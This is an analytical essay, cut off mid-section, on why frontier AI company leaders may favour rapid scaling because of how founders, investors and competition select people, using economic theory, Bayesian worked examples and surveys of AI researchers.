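# How investors and markets select AI leaders who believe in rapid scaling

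## The claim, its origins and the background it needs

Frontier AI companies are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Many of their leaders believe in rapid scaling, which means building more capable systems as fast as money, chips and research allow. This belief also suits their companies' interests. Critics tend to explain the match by supposing that the leaders don't mean what they say or have talked themselves into it. A selection explanation is an alternative to both. It holds that a group's beliefs can shift because of who enters the group, rises in it, stays and survives, even if nobody in it has ever changed their mind.

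Suppose ten equally able people could each start an AI company. They have read the same research but sincerely disagree about whether rapid scaling is wise. Four think it is, and they start companies. The six who do not teach, write other kinds of software, or publish warnings. Some years later, an observer interviews the head of every AI company and finds that they all favour rapid scaling. No one lied or adopted that view because it was convenient. The original ten are still split four to six, but the observer interviewed only those who had started companies.

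Founding a company is one stage at which this can happen. Others are raising money from investors, getting promoted, and competing with rivals, since a company that falls too far behind may not survive. Here, a filter is any stage that some people or companies pass and others do not. A filter can change the mix of beliefs among those who pass even if nobody is selecting for beliefs, and several weak filters in a row can have as much effect as one strict filter. This shows only that people in an industry could come to agree in this way, and finding out whether that happened at AI companies requires evidence.

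### Kinds of belief, and three questions about them

A growth-compatible belief is one that permits or recommends rapid scaling. It may be factual (the risk is manageable), strategic (others will build the technology anyway, so a careful company should be at the frontier) or moral (the benefits justify the risk). *Making Sense of the Death Race* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects statements that include examples of each. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares chose the quotations as opponents of AI companies, since they think superhuman AI would kill everyone.

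Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offers an example of a belief about the facts. He put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, and took comfort in the remaining 75 to 90 percent. Elon Musk expressed a strategic belief in 2025. He had once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but he concluded that it was coming regardless and that he would rather take part than watch. The moral examples are starker. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Musk of favouring humans over the digital life of the future, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

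Whether a person chooses to build AI depends on the combination of these beliefs. Someone who accepts Amodei's odds and thinks nobody else would build the technology has a strong reason not to build it. If the same person shares Musk's view that it will happen anyway, those odds become a reason to build it first and more carefully. So a filter that selects people willing to build will let through some who hold quite alarming views of the danger but whose strategy or values still lead them to build.

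Arguments about AI leaders often confuse whether a leader's belief is sincere, whether it is true, and why the person who holds it has the job. An executive can fully believe the case for scaling and still owe the position to that belief, because a board would otherwise have appointed someone else. Critics sometimes wrongly treat financial incentives as proof of insincerity, and leaders sometimes wrongly treat their sincerity as an answer to concerns about those incentives.

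The four founders in the example might be right about scaling and the six others wrong, and the process that sorted them would look the same either way. But selection makes the founders' agreement weaker evidence that they are right. If ten people with different starting points had looked into the question and all reached the same answer, their agreement would be much stronger evidence than agreement among people who were selected because they already held that answer.

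### Three routes from incentive to behaviour

Selection is one of several ways incentives act on people. *Unconscious Economics*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists three: incentives can motivate people consciously, reinforce some of their behaviour without their noticing, or select among them. One of its examples is video makers whose pay depends on the number of views. Some deliberately write titles that bait people into clicking. Others make videos they like, do more of whatever seems to work, and drift towards bait without ever deciding to. Still others write that sort of title by nature, and they gain more views and influence until they are the ones everybody watches, which can happen without any video maker changing.

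The post's other main example, about salespeople on commission, shows how an early filter can shape later ones, because the people who pass it go on to judge the next candidates. Suppose the more ruthless salespeople sell more and so rise to positions where they set policy. They may then choose, in good faith, the policies that seem most reasonable to them, and these will tend to suit ruthless salespeople.

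In AI, an executive on the conscious route privately thinks scaling is reckless but says otherwise to keep the money coming. Under reinforcement, an executive notices, half-aware, that confident talk goes down well with investors and staff, and ends up believing it. Only the first executive is insincere. Reinforcement is a psychological explanation, in which a person's own beliefs move towards what serves that person or the organisation. Another is motivated reasoning, the habit of weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants, which psychologists have studied in experiments. A reader of the post proposed imitation as a further mechanism, in which people look for someone who seems to be winning and copy them. Imitation also changes individuals, but it needs winners to copy, and selection may supply them.

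*Unconscious Economics* ranks selection as probably more important than conscious motivation, but offers no data to support this. When a reader objected that YouTube can adjust its recommendations to punish misleading titles, the author replied that the argument was from first principles, not an empirical claim about YouTube. The objection is still useful because what a filter favours depends on whoever sets it, and they can change it.

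### Elster's demand for a mechanism

Another reader of the post pointed out that the social theorist Jon Elster had already drawn the same distinctions. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster (2007) starts from the principle that causes come before their effects, so an event can't be explained by its later benefits. For example, anthropologists have argued that blood feuds keep populations at a sustainable size. Elster objects that even if they do, the benefit could be an accident. To explain feuding by its benefits, one has to identify a feedback mechanism through which the results of past feuds make further feuds more likely, and the first feud must still have had some other cause.

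"AI executives believe in scaling because the belief is good for business" has the same gap as the sentence about blood feuds, because it names a benefit without explaining how that benefit sustains the belief. Elster allows two main explanations. One is reinforcement, as when an infant first cries from pain, its parents pick it up, and it then cries more often. The other is selection, in which individuals stay the same but the make-up of the group changes. Anyone who explains AI leaders' beliefs by selection therefore needs to show who filters out whom, at what point, and on what grounds. They also need a separate explanation for why opinions differed in the first place, since some people favoured scaling before there was a company to profit from it.

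Elster also distinguishes kinds of selection by intent. He describes market competition as eliminating firms blindly, whereas animal breeders choose on purpose. He quotes Darwin on a case in between. A man who keeps pointers tries to own good dogs and breeds from his best, with no thought of altering the breed, but over time the breed changes. Investors seem closest to this middle case. They choose deliberately among founders and want good returns, but they can prefer founders with conviction without having an opinion about what the industry as a whole should believe.

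But Elster thinks that people's choices explain more of social life than selection does, though he admits that this is an intuition nobody can prove rigorously. In his view, markets select effectively only if they eliminate inefficient firms quickly relative to how fast conditions change, and he doubts that they now do. Large corporations can also shape the conditions that are supposed to select them. In politics, he argues, elections favour people who care about winning, but the winners may also care about other things. He names a line of French politicians, from Jean Jaurès to Michel Rocard, who plainly wanted social justice. A review of *Explaining Social Behavior* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that explanations by feedback are common and powerful in social science, and that some such process must underlie efficient markets.

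Elster's doubt about markets weakens the argument here less than it might appear to, because he is disputing the economists' claim that selection makes firms act as if they had calculated the most profitable decision. A tilt in an industry's opinions is a far weaker result, and founding and funding can produce it in a single round, without generations of bankruptcies. The point about politicians does apply here. A leader needs beliefs compatible with growth to pass the filters, but may also care about many other things, including safety.

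### From markets to newsrooms to AI companies

The economic version of the idea goes back to Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), which argued that markets select survivors by the profits they actually make, whatever reasoning or luck lay behind those profits. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still driving are on that road, and an onlooker might well call them wise. If the petrol then moves to another road, a new pattern of traffic appears, although no traveller has changed course.

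Noam Chomsky, the linguist and critic of American foreign policy, applied reasoning like Alchian's to what people think rather than what firms do. In February 1996 the British journalist Andrew Marr interviewed him for the television programme *The Big Idea*; *Noam Chomsky on Propaganda* (2015) is a viewer's transcript. Chomsky argued that the Western press serves power without anyone censoring it. Marr inferred that journalists like himself must be censoring themselves. Chomsky disagreed, and described a filtering system that began in kindergarten and selected for obedience, imperfectly but well enough. When Marr asked how Chomsky could know that Marr was self-censoring, Chomsky replied that he was sure Marr believed everything he was saying, but "if you believe something different, you wouldn't be sitting where you're sitting".

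Chomsky's reply concedes that Marr is sincere and turns to why he had the job. It is weak evidence, because it fits every journalist in a good post equally well. Testing it would mean finding people who believed something different and learning what happened to them. Marr objected that he knew plenty of difficult, argumentative journalists, and Chomsky granted that some of the best reporters regard the media as a sham and slip things through when they see an opening. Chomsky also said that training instills a flattering picture of the profession in journalists, so his filter changes people's beliefs as well as selecting for them.

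Chomsky's better evidence in the interview concerns whole newspapers. Britain once had a popular social democratic press, he said, including the *Daily Herald*, which had a devoted readership and a far larger circulation than other papers. By the 1960s it had gone, which he attributed to the pressure of capital. If that history is right, a point of view can lose its place in an industry while it still has an audience, simply because the organisations expressing it could not finance themselves.

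Yudkowsky and Soares give the fullest statement of the idea as it applies to AI, in a passage headed "What Kind of Person Does It Take?" They recall that in 2015, people got puzzled looks if they seriously expected superintelligence to destroy the world and said this was unacceptable. Some people at the time did think that controlling such a system might be as hard as launching a rocket, but Yudkowsky and Soares write that none of those people founded OpenAI. In their account, those who genuinely understood the threat "simply didn't start AI companies", and those who did start them had "found some way to convince themselves that everything would be fine".

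The first of those two phrases describes selection and the second describes self-persuasion, but the passage doesn't distinguish them. The founders may have been less worried from the outset, or they may have been as worried as anyone and persuaded themselves otherwise because they wanted to build. The two processes may also have combined, so that the people who ended up in charge were unusually good at reassuring themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to lean towards the combination, since they describe the leaders as the kind of people who were *able* to convince themselves. Their evidence is that they spoke to many of these people beforehand and know that nearly all had seen the arguments, but this doesn't show what the founders believed before they had a company to run.

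A further difficulty is that some founders have warned of the danger themselves. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Yudkowsky and Soares quote both remarks and say their guess is that people who talk like this have not really absorbed what they are saying. But if founding a company counts as proof that the founder never really understood the danger, no founder could be a counterexample. Their version also assumes that the danger is as great as they think. The selection explanation doesn't need that assumption, and it is easier to test when stated neutrally, as the claim that people who judged rapid scaling unwise, rightly or wrongly, were less likely to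 start these companies.

One of their observations helps to separate the two processes. Engineers at AI companies now often say that if they do not build the technology, China will. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, nobody gave that reason when OpenAI began. A belief that emerged after the company was founded cannot have influenced who founded it, though it may well affect who joins and who stays.

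### Why these companies need so much outside money

Investors can influence which leaders succeed only where companies need their money, and few industries have needed it more than frontier AI. A frontier AI company must pay for chips and data centres before the models that run on them earn anything, and it must commit to the next round of capacity while customers are still getting used to the last. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

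OpenAI needs investors to cover its losses, while Anthropic has needed them mainly so that suppliers will accept promises far beyond its present income. Google DeepMind, whose parent company can pay out of its own profits, answers to a corporate board instead. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which examines the company's stock-market listing documents, found that Anthropic took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. But it had also signed contracts for computing capacity worth $630 billion, nearly forty times its revenue for that half-year, and it cannot cancel 70 percent of them by value. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion, and notes that the company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand.

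A person who thinks rapid scaling is unwise can write a book or run a university laboratory without billions of dollars from investors, but can hardly run a frontier AI company without them. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the chief executive of every major AI company wants to "disarm" but cannot do it alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove the executive. In remarks that NDTV carried, Russell added that some of the executives had said so in public and others had told him privately.

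Outsiders cannot check the private conversations. If Russell is right, though, investors select leaders for their conduct. They can see whether a chief executive slows down, but they cannot directly see what the executive believes. They would therefore keep both enthusiasts and reluctant leaders who race anyway. Sincere enthusiasm would prevail among leaders only if the reluctant ones never took the job, tired of it and left, or came to believe in what they were doing.

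## How careful judgment by every individual can still produce an overoptimistic group

Filters can shift an industry's beliefs in one direction only if people start with different beliefs, those beliefs affect their chances of getting through, and the beliefs persist once they are in. All of this can happen while everyone weighs the evidence honestly and competently, which is why selection can be said to work "even if no individual is biased". That is true at the moment of entry, but it needs qualifying once the entrants can see who stayed out.

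A filter can favour optimists only if people's beliefs differ. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias*, modelled investors who judge projects by their private impressions, and the overoptimism disappears if they all receive the same impression. The investors could still be wrong, but no more so than anyone else. Beliefs about AI clearly do vary. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) cites data from over 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disaster on the largest scale, so about half or more put the chance lower. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out the premises of one optimist, the computer scientist Yann LeCun. He holds that people have little reason to build machines with a drive to dominate, that engineers can give some kinds of AI explicit guardrails, and that breakthroughs will spread too fast for anyone to gain a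 lasting advantage.

The second condition fails if selection is unrelated to people's beliefs. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a rule under which only the tallest person able to start a project may decide whether to go ahead. Tall people are presumably no more optimistic than short ones, so the rule doesn't favor optimists. But an indirect link is enough to favor them, since investors who cared only about stamina would still end up funding optimists if optimists had more of it.

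The physicist Joseph Rotblat is an example of someone whose belief didn't persist. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell no one. After war broke out he judged that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's own project. Bostrom and his co-authors recount that he later decided he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. If everyone who joined such a project revised their views in this way, selection at entry would have no lasting effect, but if only some do, and they leave, the people who remain are more convinced than the original group.

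### A worked example

Suppose the true net value of rapid scaling is −0.5, on a scale where 0 means the benefits and harms cancel out. Nobody knows this value, but many equally able people start with the same prior, or belief before seeing any evidence. They think scaling is as likely to be good as bad, and that its value is probably not far from zero. Their prior is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1.

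Each person then receives one private signal, which might represent a few years of reading and laboratory work. The signal equals the true value plus a random error. The errors also follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so a signal is as likely to be too low as too high. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, people weight the prior and the signal by their reliability. Here the two are equally reliable, so the right estimate is halfway between the prior mean of 0 and the signal. A signal of +0.8 gives an estimate of +0.4, and a signal of −0.6 gives −0.3. Everyone whose estimate is above zero starts an AI company.

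A person enters if their estimate is above zero, which requires an error larger than +0.5. About 31 percent of people have one. Their errors average +1.14, so their signals average +0.64 and their estimates +0.32. The average estimate in the whole population is −0.25, because the prior pulls everyone's estimate halfway to zero. Among the 69 percent who stay out, the average is about −0.50, which happens to be almost exactly right. Every entrant wrongly thinks scaling is worthwhile, although each calculated correctly and none preferred a convenient answer.

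But these people are not overoptimistic by habit. Their prior allowed for many possible values, and if scaling had turned out to be very good, the same method would have left them too gloomy:

| True value of scaling | Share who enter | Entrants' average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 16% | +0.26 | +1.26 |
| −0.5 | 31% | +0.32 | +0.82 |
| 0 | 50% | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| +0.5 | 69% | +0.50 | about 0 |
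| +1.0 | 84% | +0.64 | −0.36 |
| +1.5 | 93% | +0.82 | −0.68 |

Entrants are calibrated in the statistical sense. When each possible true value is weighted by its prior probability and by the number of people who would then enter, their errors cancel exactly. Their estimates average +0.56, and so do the true values. But this average covers every world that might have existed. If the true value is actually −0.5, the founders who enter are too optimistic, and the errors that would balance their optimism belong to worlds that never came about.

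Founders could also correct their estimates by counting how many people decided not to start a company. Suppose ten people considered it and three went ahead. A typical founder, whose estimate is +0.32, learns that the other seven decided against it. If she knows that they began with her prior and reasoned as well as she did, she can infer that each of them received a discouraging signal. Using Bayes' rule to account for those seven decisions and those of the two other founders lowers her estimate to about −0.46, so she should close the company. With thousands of people, she could infer the true value almost exactly from just the share who entered.

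Honest errors and selection are therefore enough to make a group of founders overoptimistic. Their optimism will last only if they started from different priors, cannot see who stayed out, or see this but fail to adjust their estimates for it.

### Refusals that nobody sees

A founder can count rival companies more easily than the people who considered starting one and decided against it. *Biased Social Learning*, by Herrera and Hörner, analyses this problem for rational people who arrive at random times and see only those who invested before them. A period without investment might mean that several people declined or that nobody arrived, so observers learn something from it, but less than they would from a full record of who declined.

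In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck had experimental subjects decide in turn whether to invest. Each subject had a private signal and knew how many predecessors had invested, but not how many had declined. Some subjects disregarded their own signal and declined to invest, which fully rational players would not have done in that game. Subjects sometimes invested one after another regardless of their signals, but less often than the theory predicted. If anything, the subjects seemed too reluctant to invest, and they did not appear to overlook the refusals they couldn't see.

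The subjects knew that the game hid refusals, however, and founders have no such reminder. Jehiel cites experiments in which people failed to account for selection when the bias in their sample was not obvious or was hard to adjust for. The investors in Jehiel's model make this mistake when they learn only from funded projects. *Moonshots, Investment Booms, and Selection Bias in the Transmission of Cultural Traits* draws a similar conclusion about firms deciding whether to copy a practice from one another. If bad outcomes are more likely to stay hidden, firms that do not allow for this become too optimistic and adopt the practice in a boom, which may collapse or last forever.

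### Choosing what one happens to overrate

A group can stay overoptimistic even when every refusal is public, because its members may start with different beliefs. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) models rational people who initially disagree about which actions will succeed. Each person picks the action they think is most likely to work, so they are more likely to pick one whose chances they overestimate than one whose chances they underestimate.

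Suppose three careers each have a true 50 percent chance of success. People rate each career at either 40 or 60 percent, at random, so their ratings are right on average. Everyone then takes the career they rate highest. One person in eight rates all three at 40 percent, and the other seven take a career they rate at 60 percent, so the average rating people give their own career is 57.5 percent. With two careers to choose from, it would be 55 percent. If people disagreed more widely, rating the three careers at either 30 or 70 percent, it would be 65 percent. Santos-Pinto and Sobel, in *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments*, note that Van den Steen proved that, in general, excess optimism rises with the number of projects and with the spread of beliefs.

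Van den Steen's argument implies that people running frontier AI companies will tend to overrate what such companies can achieve, and that university researchers will tend to overrate university research. It also implies that people who make a career of opposing AI companies will tend to overrate their chances of stopping them.

A closely related result involves only one decision-maker. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. Someone who knows this can lower the highest estimates before choosing. That remedy doesn't settle a disagreement over priors, because each person in Van den Steen's model has already made whatever corrections their own prior calls for and thinks the others are the ones overestimating their chances.

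Scholars disagree about whether rational people can differ like this. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who share a prior, and who have common knowledge of each other's conclusions and rationality, cannot go on disagreeing. In *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision*, which models managers and their staff, Van den Steen (2001) argues that rational people need not share a prior, because Bayes' rule governs only how they revise their beliefs. Without relevant information, they have no rational basis for agreeing on a starting point. Someone who believes that a colleague disagrees only because they started from a different prior has no reason to change their own mind. In the worked example, a founder who thought this about the seven people who stayed out would keep her estimate of +0.32.

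The argument makes it harder to call the founders overoptimistic, because the word needs a standard. Van den Steen's 2001 model measures profits against a reference belief, which might belong to a company's board, to financial markets, or to an ideal observer who knows the true odds, though no such observer exists for AI. A critic who says founders' priors are too hopeful is claiming that some other prior is better, and the arithmetic of selection cannot establish that.

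More evidence may not bring people into agreement quickly either. In *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents*, Van den Steen argued that people with differing priors give too much weight to information whose precision they overestimate, and too little to information whose precision they underestimate. This makes them too sure of their conclusions, and the problem tends to get worse as they gather more data. He also argued in the 2004 paper that they will credit success to their own choices and blame failure on outside events, so they learn less from setbacks than they should. Lemoine (2025), however, found that rational people misjudge their own ability on average but can become either overconfident or underconfident.

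### When the most optimistic person decides for everyone

In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. One of them, the landowner Thomas Austin, did so, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Bostrom and his co-authors use the case to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, and each acts on their own judgment, the step will be taken too often, because the person who judges it most favourably decides for everyone.

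Suppose that the step is harmful and that each person, judging independently, has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that all *N* people hold back is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In the worked example *p* is 0.31, and the chance that somebody starts a company is 52 percent with two potential founders, 84 percent with five and nearly 98 percent with ten. The people in the model are neither selfish nor biased towards optimism. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, in which the average judgment of a sufficiently competent group gets closer to the truth as the group grows. Here the outcome depends on the most optimistic judgment, which gets further from the truth as the group grows.

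The number of potential founders matters less if everyone above the bar can enter. Whether ten people or ten thousand consider founding a company, about 31 percent will do it, and those founders' average estimate will be about +0.32. The highest estimate does rise with the size of the group, from about +0.52 in a typical group of ten to +1.00 in a typical group of a hundred. A larger pool of potential founders therefore makes AI leaders more optimistic only if some later stage selects the most optimistic founders, or if those founders can commit everyone else.

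More generally, wider disagreement can make entrants both more numerous and more optimistic. Suppose that people's estimates centre on the true value of −0.5 and that they act on them without any discount. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, 16 percent of people enter, with an average estimate of +0.26. Doubling the standard deviation to 1 raises these figures to 31 percent and +0.64, and doubling it again to 2 raises them to 40 percent and +1.43. Careful Bayesians who share a prior do not behave like this, because they put less weight on evidence they know to be noisy. In the original example, doubling the size of the errors would lead more people to enter but lower the entrants' average estimate from +0.32 to about +0.29.

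A potential founder can avoid the curse without talking to anyone. Experienced bidders in an auction know that the winner is often the person who most overestimated the prize, so they bid less than they think it is worth. A founder can reason similarly. Her decision changes the outcome only if everyone else holds back, so she should ask what the project is worth in that case. Bostrom and his co-authors calculate the resulting thresholds for the same prior and errors as in the example above. With two potential actors, each should go ahead only on a signal above 0.54, and with four, only on a signal above 1. If four potential founders followed that rule when the true value was −0.5, the chance that any of them went ahead would fall from 77 to 24 percent. The rule would also lead them to pass up some good projects.

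Frontier AI doesn't fit the model neatly, because Bostrom and his co-authors assume that the step has the same value whoever takes it, whereas AI founders often argue that it matters a great deal who gets there first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the idea to a race between two developers and finds that if a developer thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's, it has more reason to move first the more it fears catastrophe. The people who enter such a race may therefore be those who most overrate their own carefulness, not necessarily those who think AI is safe. Van den Steen's argument predicts this sort of error, since people in his model disproportionately expect to outperform others.

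*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't bear out the warning, and quotes the original paper's admission that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some excess boldness did them good. Both replies are plausible, but neither is backed by data. But the objection is about whether lone actors have done more good than harm. They could have done a great deal of good and still have been more hopeful than the people who held back, as in the lower rows of the table above, where most people enter and are right to.

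### Whether ignoring the people who stayed out is a bias

A founder who can't know that others considered the question and declined makes no mistake by leaving them out. A founder who knows about them but has a different prior makes no mistake either, if Van den Steen is right that such differences can be rational. But a founder who shares their prior and knows that they declined ignores relevant evidence by carrying on as before. This is a bias in the ordinary sense of a predictable error. It isn't motivated reasoning, because people could make the same error about a question they had no stake in, such as judging how safe a mountain route is by asking only those who climbed it.

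For AI leaders, the first of these excuses is weak. Opponents of rapid scaling have published their reasons at length, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that nearly all of the leaders they spoke to had seen the arguments. We don't know how many people quietly decided against building AI, but we know that serious dissent exists. Anyone who claims that no individual is biased must therefore rely mostly on differing priors, and argue that the leaders considered the dissenters' views and reasonably attributed them to a different starting point. Some leaders may have done that, but others may never have asked why so many capable people stayed away.

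Bostrom and his co-authors point out that a vote among those able to carry out a project can be skewed, because it leaves out people who decided long ago that the project was a bad idea and so never developed the ability. An AI executive who checks an opinion with the heads of rival companies is consulting a group skewed in this way, so the check won't help.

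## Who founds AI companies and whom investors fund

### Optimists are likelier to enter the field

Someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has little reason to spend a career on it. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an undated page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, argues that this skews expert opinion. People's expectations about AI depend partly on what they know and partly on other things, such as general optimism. More optimistic people are more likely to enter the field, and the more optimistic AI researchers are more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. The experts will therefore tend to expect AGI sooner than randomly chosen people would if they had learned the same facts.

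AI Impacts used a collection of predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to estimate how large the effect might be. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI, who expected it several decades earlier than people from other fields. AI Impacts treats these gaps as rough upper limits on the bias, because AGI researchers might know more, and wishful thinking could also produce them.

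The collection is small, with 13 statements by AGI researchers since 2000, 16 by other AI researchers and a handful by everyone else, and it predates the present AI companies. It also concerns when AI will arrive, which is only loosely related to whether building it quickly is wise. Someone who expects AGI soon may want to build it or to stop it. In a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a reader points out that people who think AGI is far off are also less likely to become leaders in AI safety. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon should therefore be common among both the builders and their most worried critics, so neither group can serve as a neutral baseline for the other.

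Research on founders in general fits the entry argument. According to Chicago Booth's *The Implications of Optimism*, entrepreneurs differ from other people more in how they perceive risk than in how much of it they are willing to bear. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed nearly 3,000 new business owners in the United States, and a third rated their own chances at ten out of ten. But they had already opened their businesses, so some may have convinced themselves only afterwards. Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999) studied people as they decided whether to enter. As Jehiel describes the experiment, subjects who chose whether to enter a contest of skill failed to consider that their rivals had also chosen to enter, presumably because those rivals also thought they were good at it.

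### How company staff differ from outside researchers

Staff at AI companies see AI differently from researchers elsewhere, but the difference is smaller than one might expect if belief affects who joins these companies.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) surveyed 1,013 people who had written for or presented at AI conferences. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics. The largest of these surveys, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), received answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024.

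| Survey | View | Company staff | University researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 63% | 55% |
| McClain and colleagues | Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 39% | 60% |
| Field | Develop more powerful AI as fast as possible | 36% | 23% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Companies should need explicit permission to train on people's work | 43% | 47% |

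Field's question is the closest to one about rapid scaling, but only 18 of the respondents worked in industry, so the gap would have closed if two or three of them had answered differently. The widest gap in the table is in trust in companies. The obvious explanation is that people distrust their own employers less, or don't go to work for companies they distrust. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI, but also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which covers the same survey, reports that about 3 percent were most worried about existential risk, with little difference between industry and academia.

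In McClain and colleagues' data, experts' optimism about AI differed more by gender than by employer. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI's effect on the country to be positive. This gap of 27 points is more than three times the gap between experts at companies and those at universities. So if most founders of AI companies are men, or if investors favour men, the leaders will be more optimistic than the field even if nobody chose them for their views on AI.

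The best evidence against a general tilt comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from several hundred experts. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists on each question about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would produce about 20. The institute concluded that a person's field does not explain their forecast. However, only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia), so any difference specific to frontier AI companies would be hard to detect.

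The heads of those companies predict much earlier dates than the panel does. In January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman expected AGI during the presidential term that was about to begin. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the panel's median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050. The definitions differ, and LEAP's is demanding. Chief executives also make their predictions in public, where investors hear them, while panellists answer anonymously. Still, the leaders' dates are some twenty years earlier than the panel's, and industry panellists barely differ from the others. This suggests that if there is a strong filter, it acts more on who leads these companies than on who works in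 the industry.

Outside forecasters seem to have been too cautious about the speed of AI progress. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, the evaluation group METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters in 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue growth. Selecting people who expected rapid progress may therefore have favored those who were closer to the truth about speed. This doesn't settle whether they are right about the danger, and the evidence on that is much harder to assess.

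### Believers who join, and people who come to believe

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI will take over AI research and so speed up its own improvement. The group included seven researchers at frontier AI companies, four who had left one, and nine academics. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to this. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. Those who had left the companies held mixed views.

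Some company staff attributed the divide to selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia to join frontier labs. Others gave reasons unrelated to who joins. One said they had seen, from inside a company, a series of arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. Another said that company leaders encourage staff to discuss these scenarios, whereas academics risk their funding or reputation by raising them. A PhD student said that academics who do so may be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These accounts suggest that universities also filter people by their views, discouraging those who expect rapid progress.

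The 25 interviewees came from 182 invitations and were chosen partly through the interviewers' own contacts, so the interviews cannot show how much each of these processes contributes. They do show that people can both expect fast progress and fear it, since 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

The same combination appeared on a larger scale in July 2026, when Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for pacing AI development. A day earlier, akrolsmir (2026) had posted a copy of the list of signatories as *Pacing the Frontier*, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories include Amodei and at least four of Anthropic's other co-founders. People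 chose whether to sign, so the list can't show what the typical employee thinks. But it does show that some people who worry about speed start AI companies, which rules out the crude version of the founding filter. These founders appear to believe that a worried person should build anyway while asking governments to make a slower pace possible for everyone.

### Why a sober investor may back an optimist

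A founder with such views still needs money, and here selection can favour optimists even if investors have no optimism of their own.

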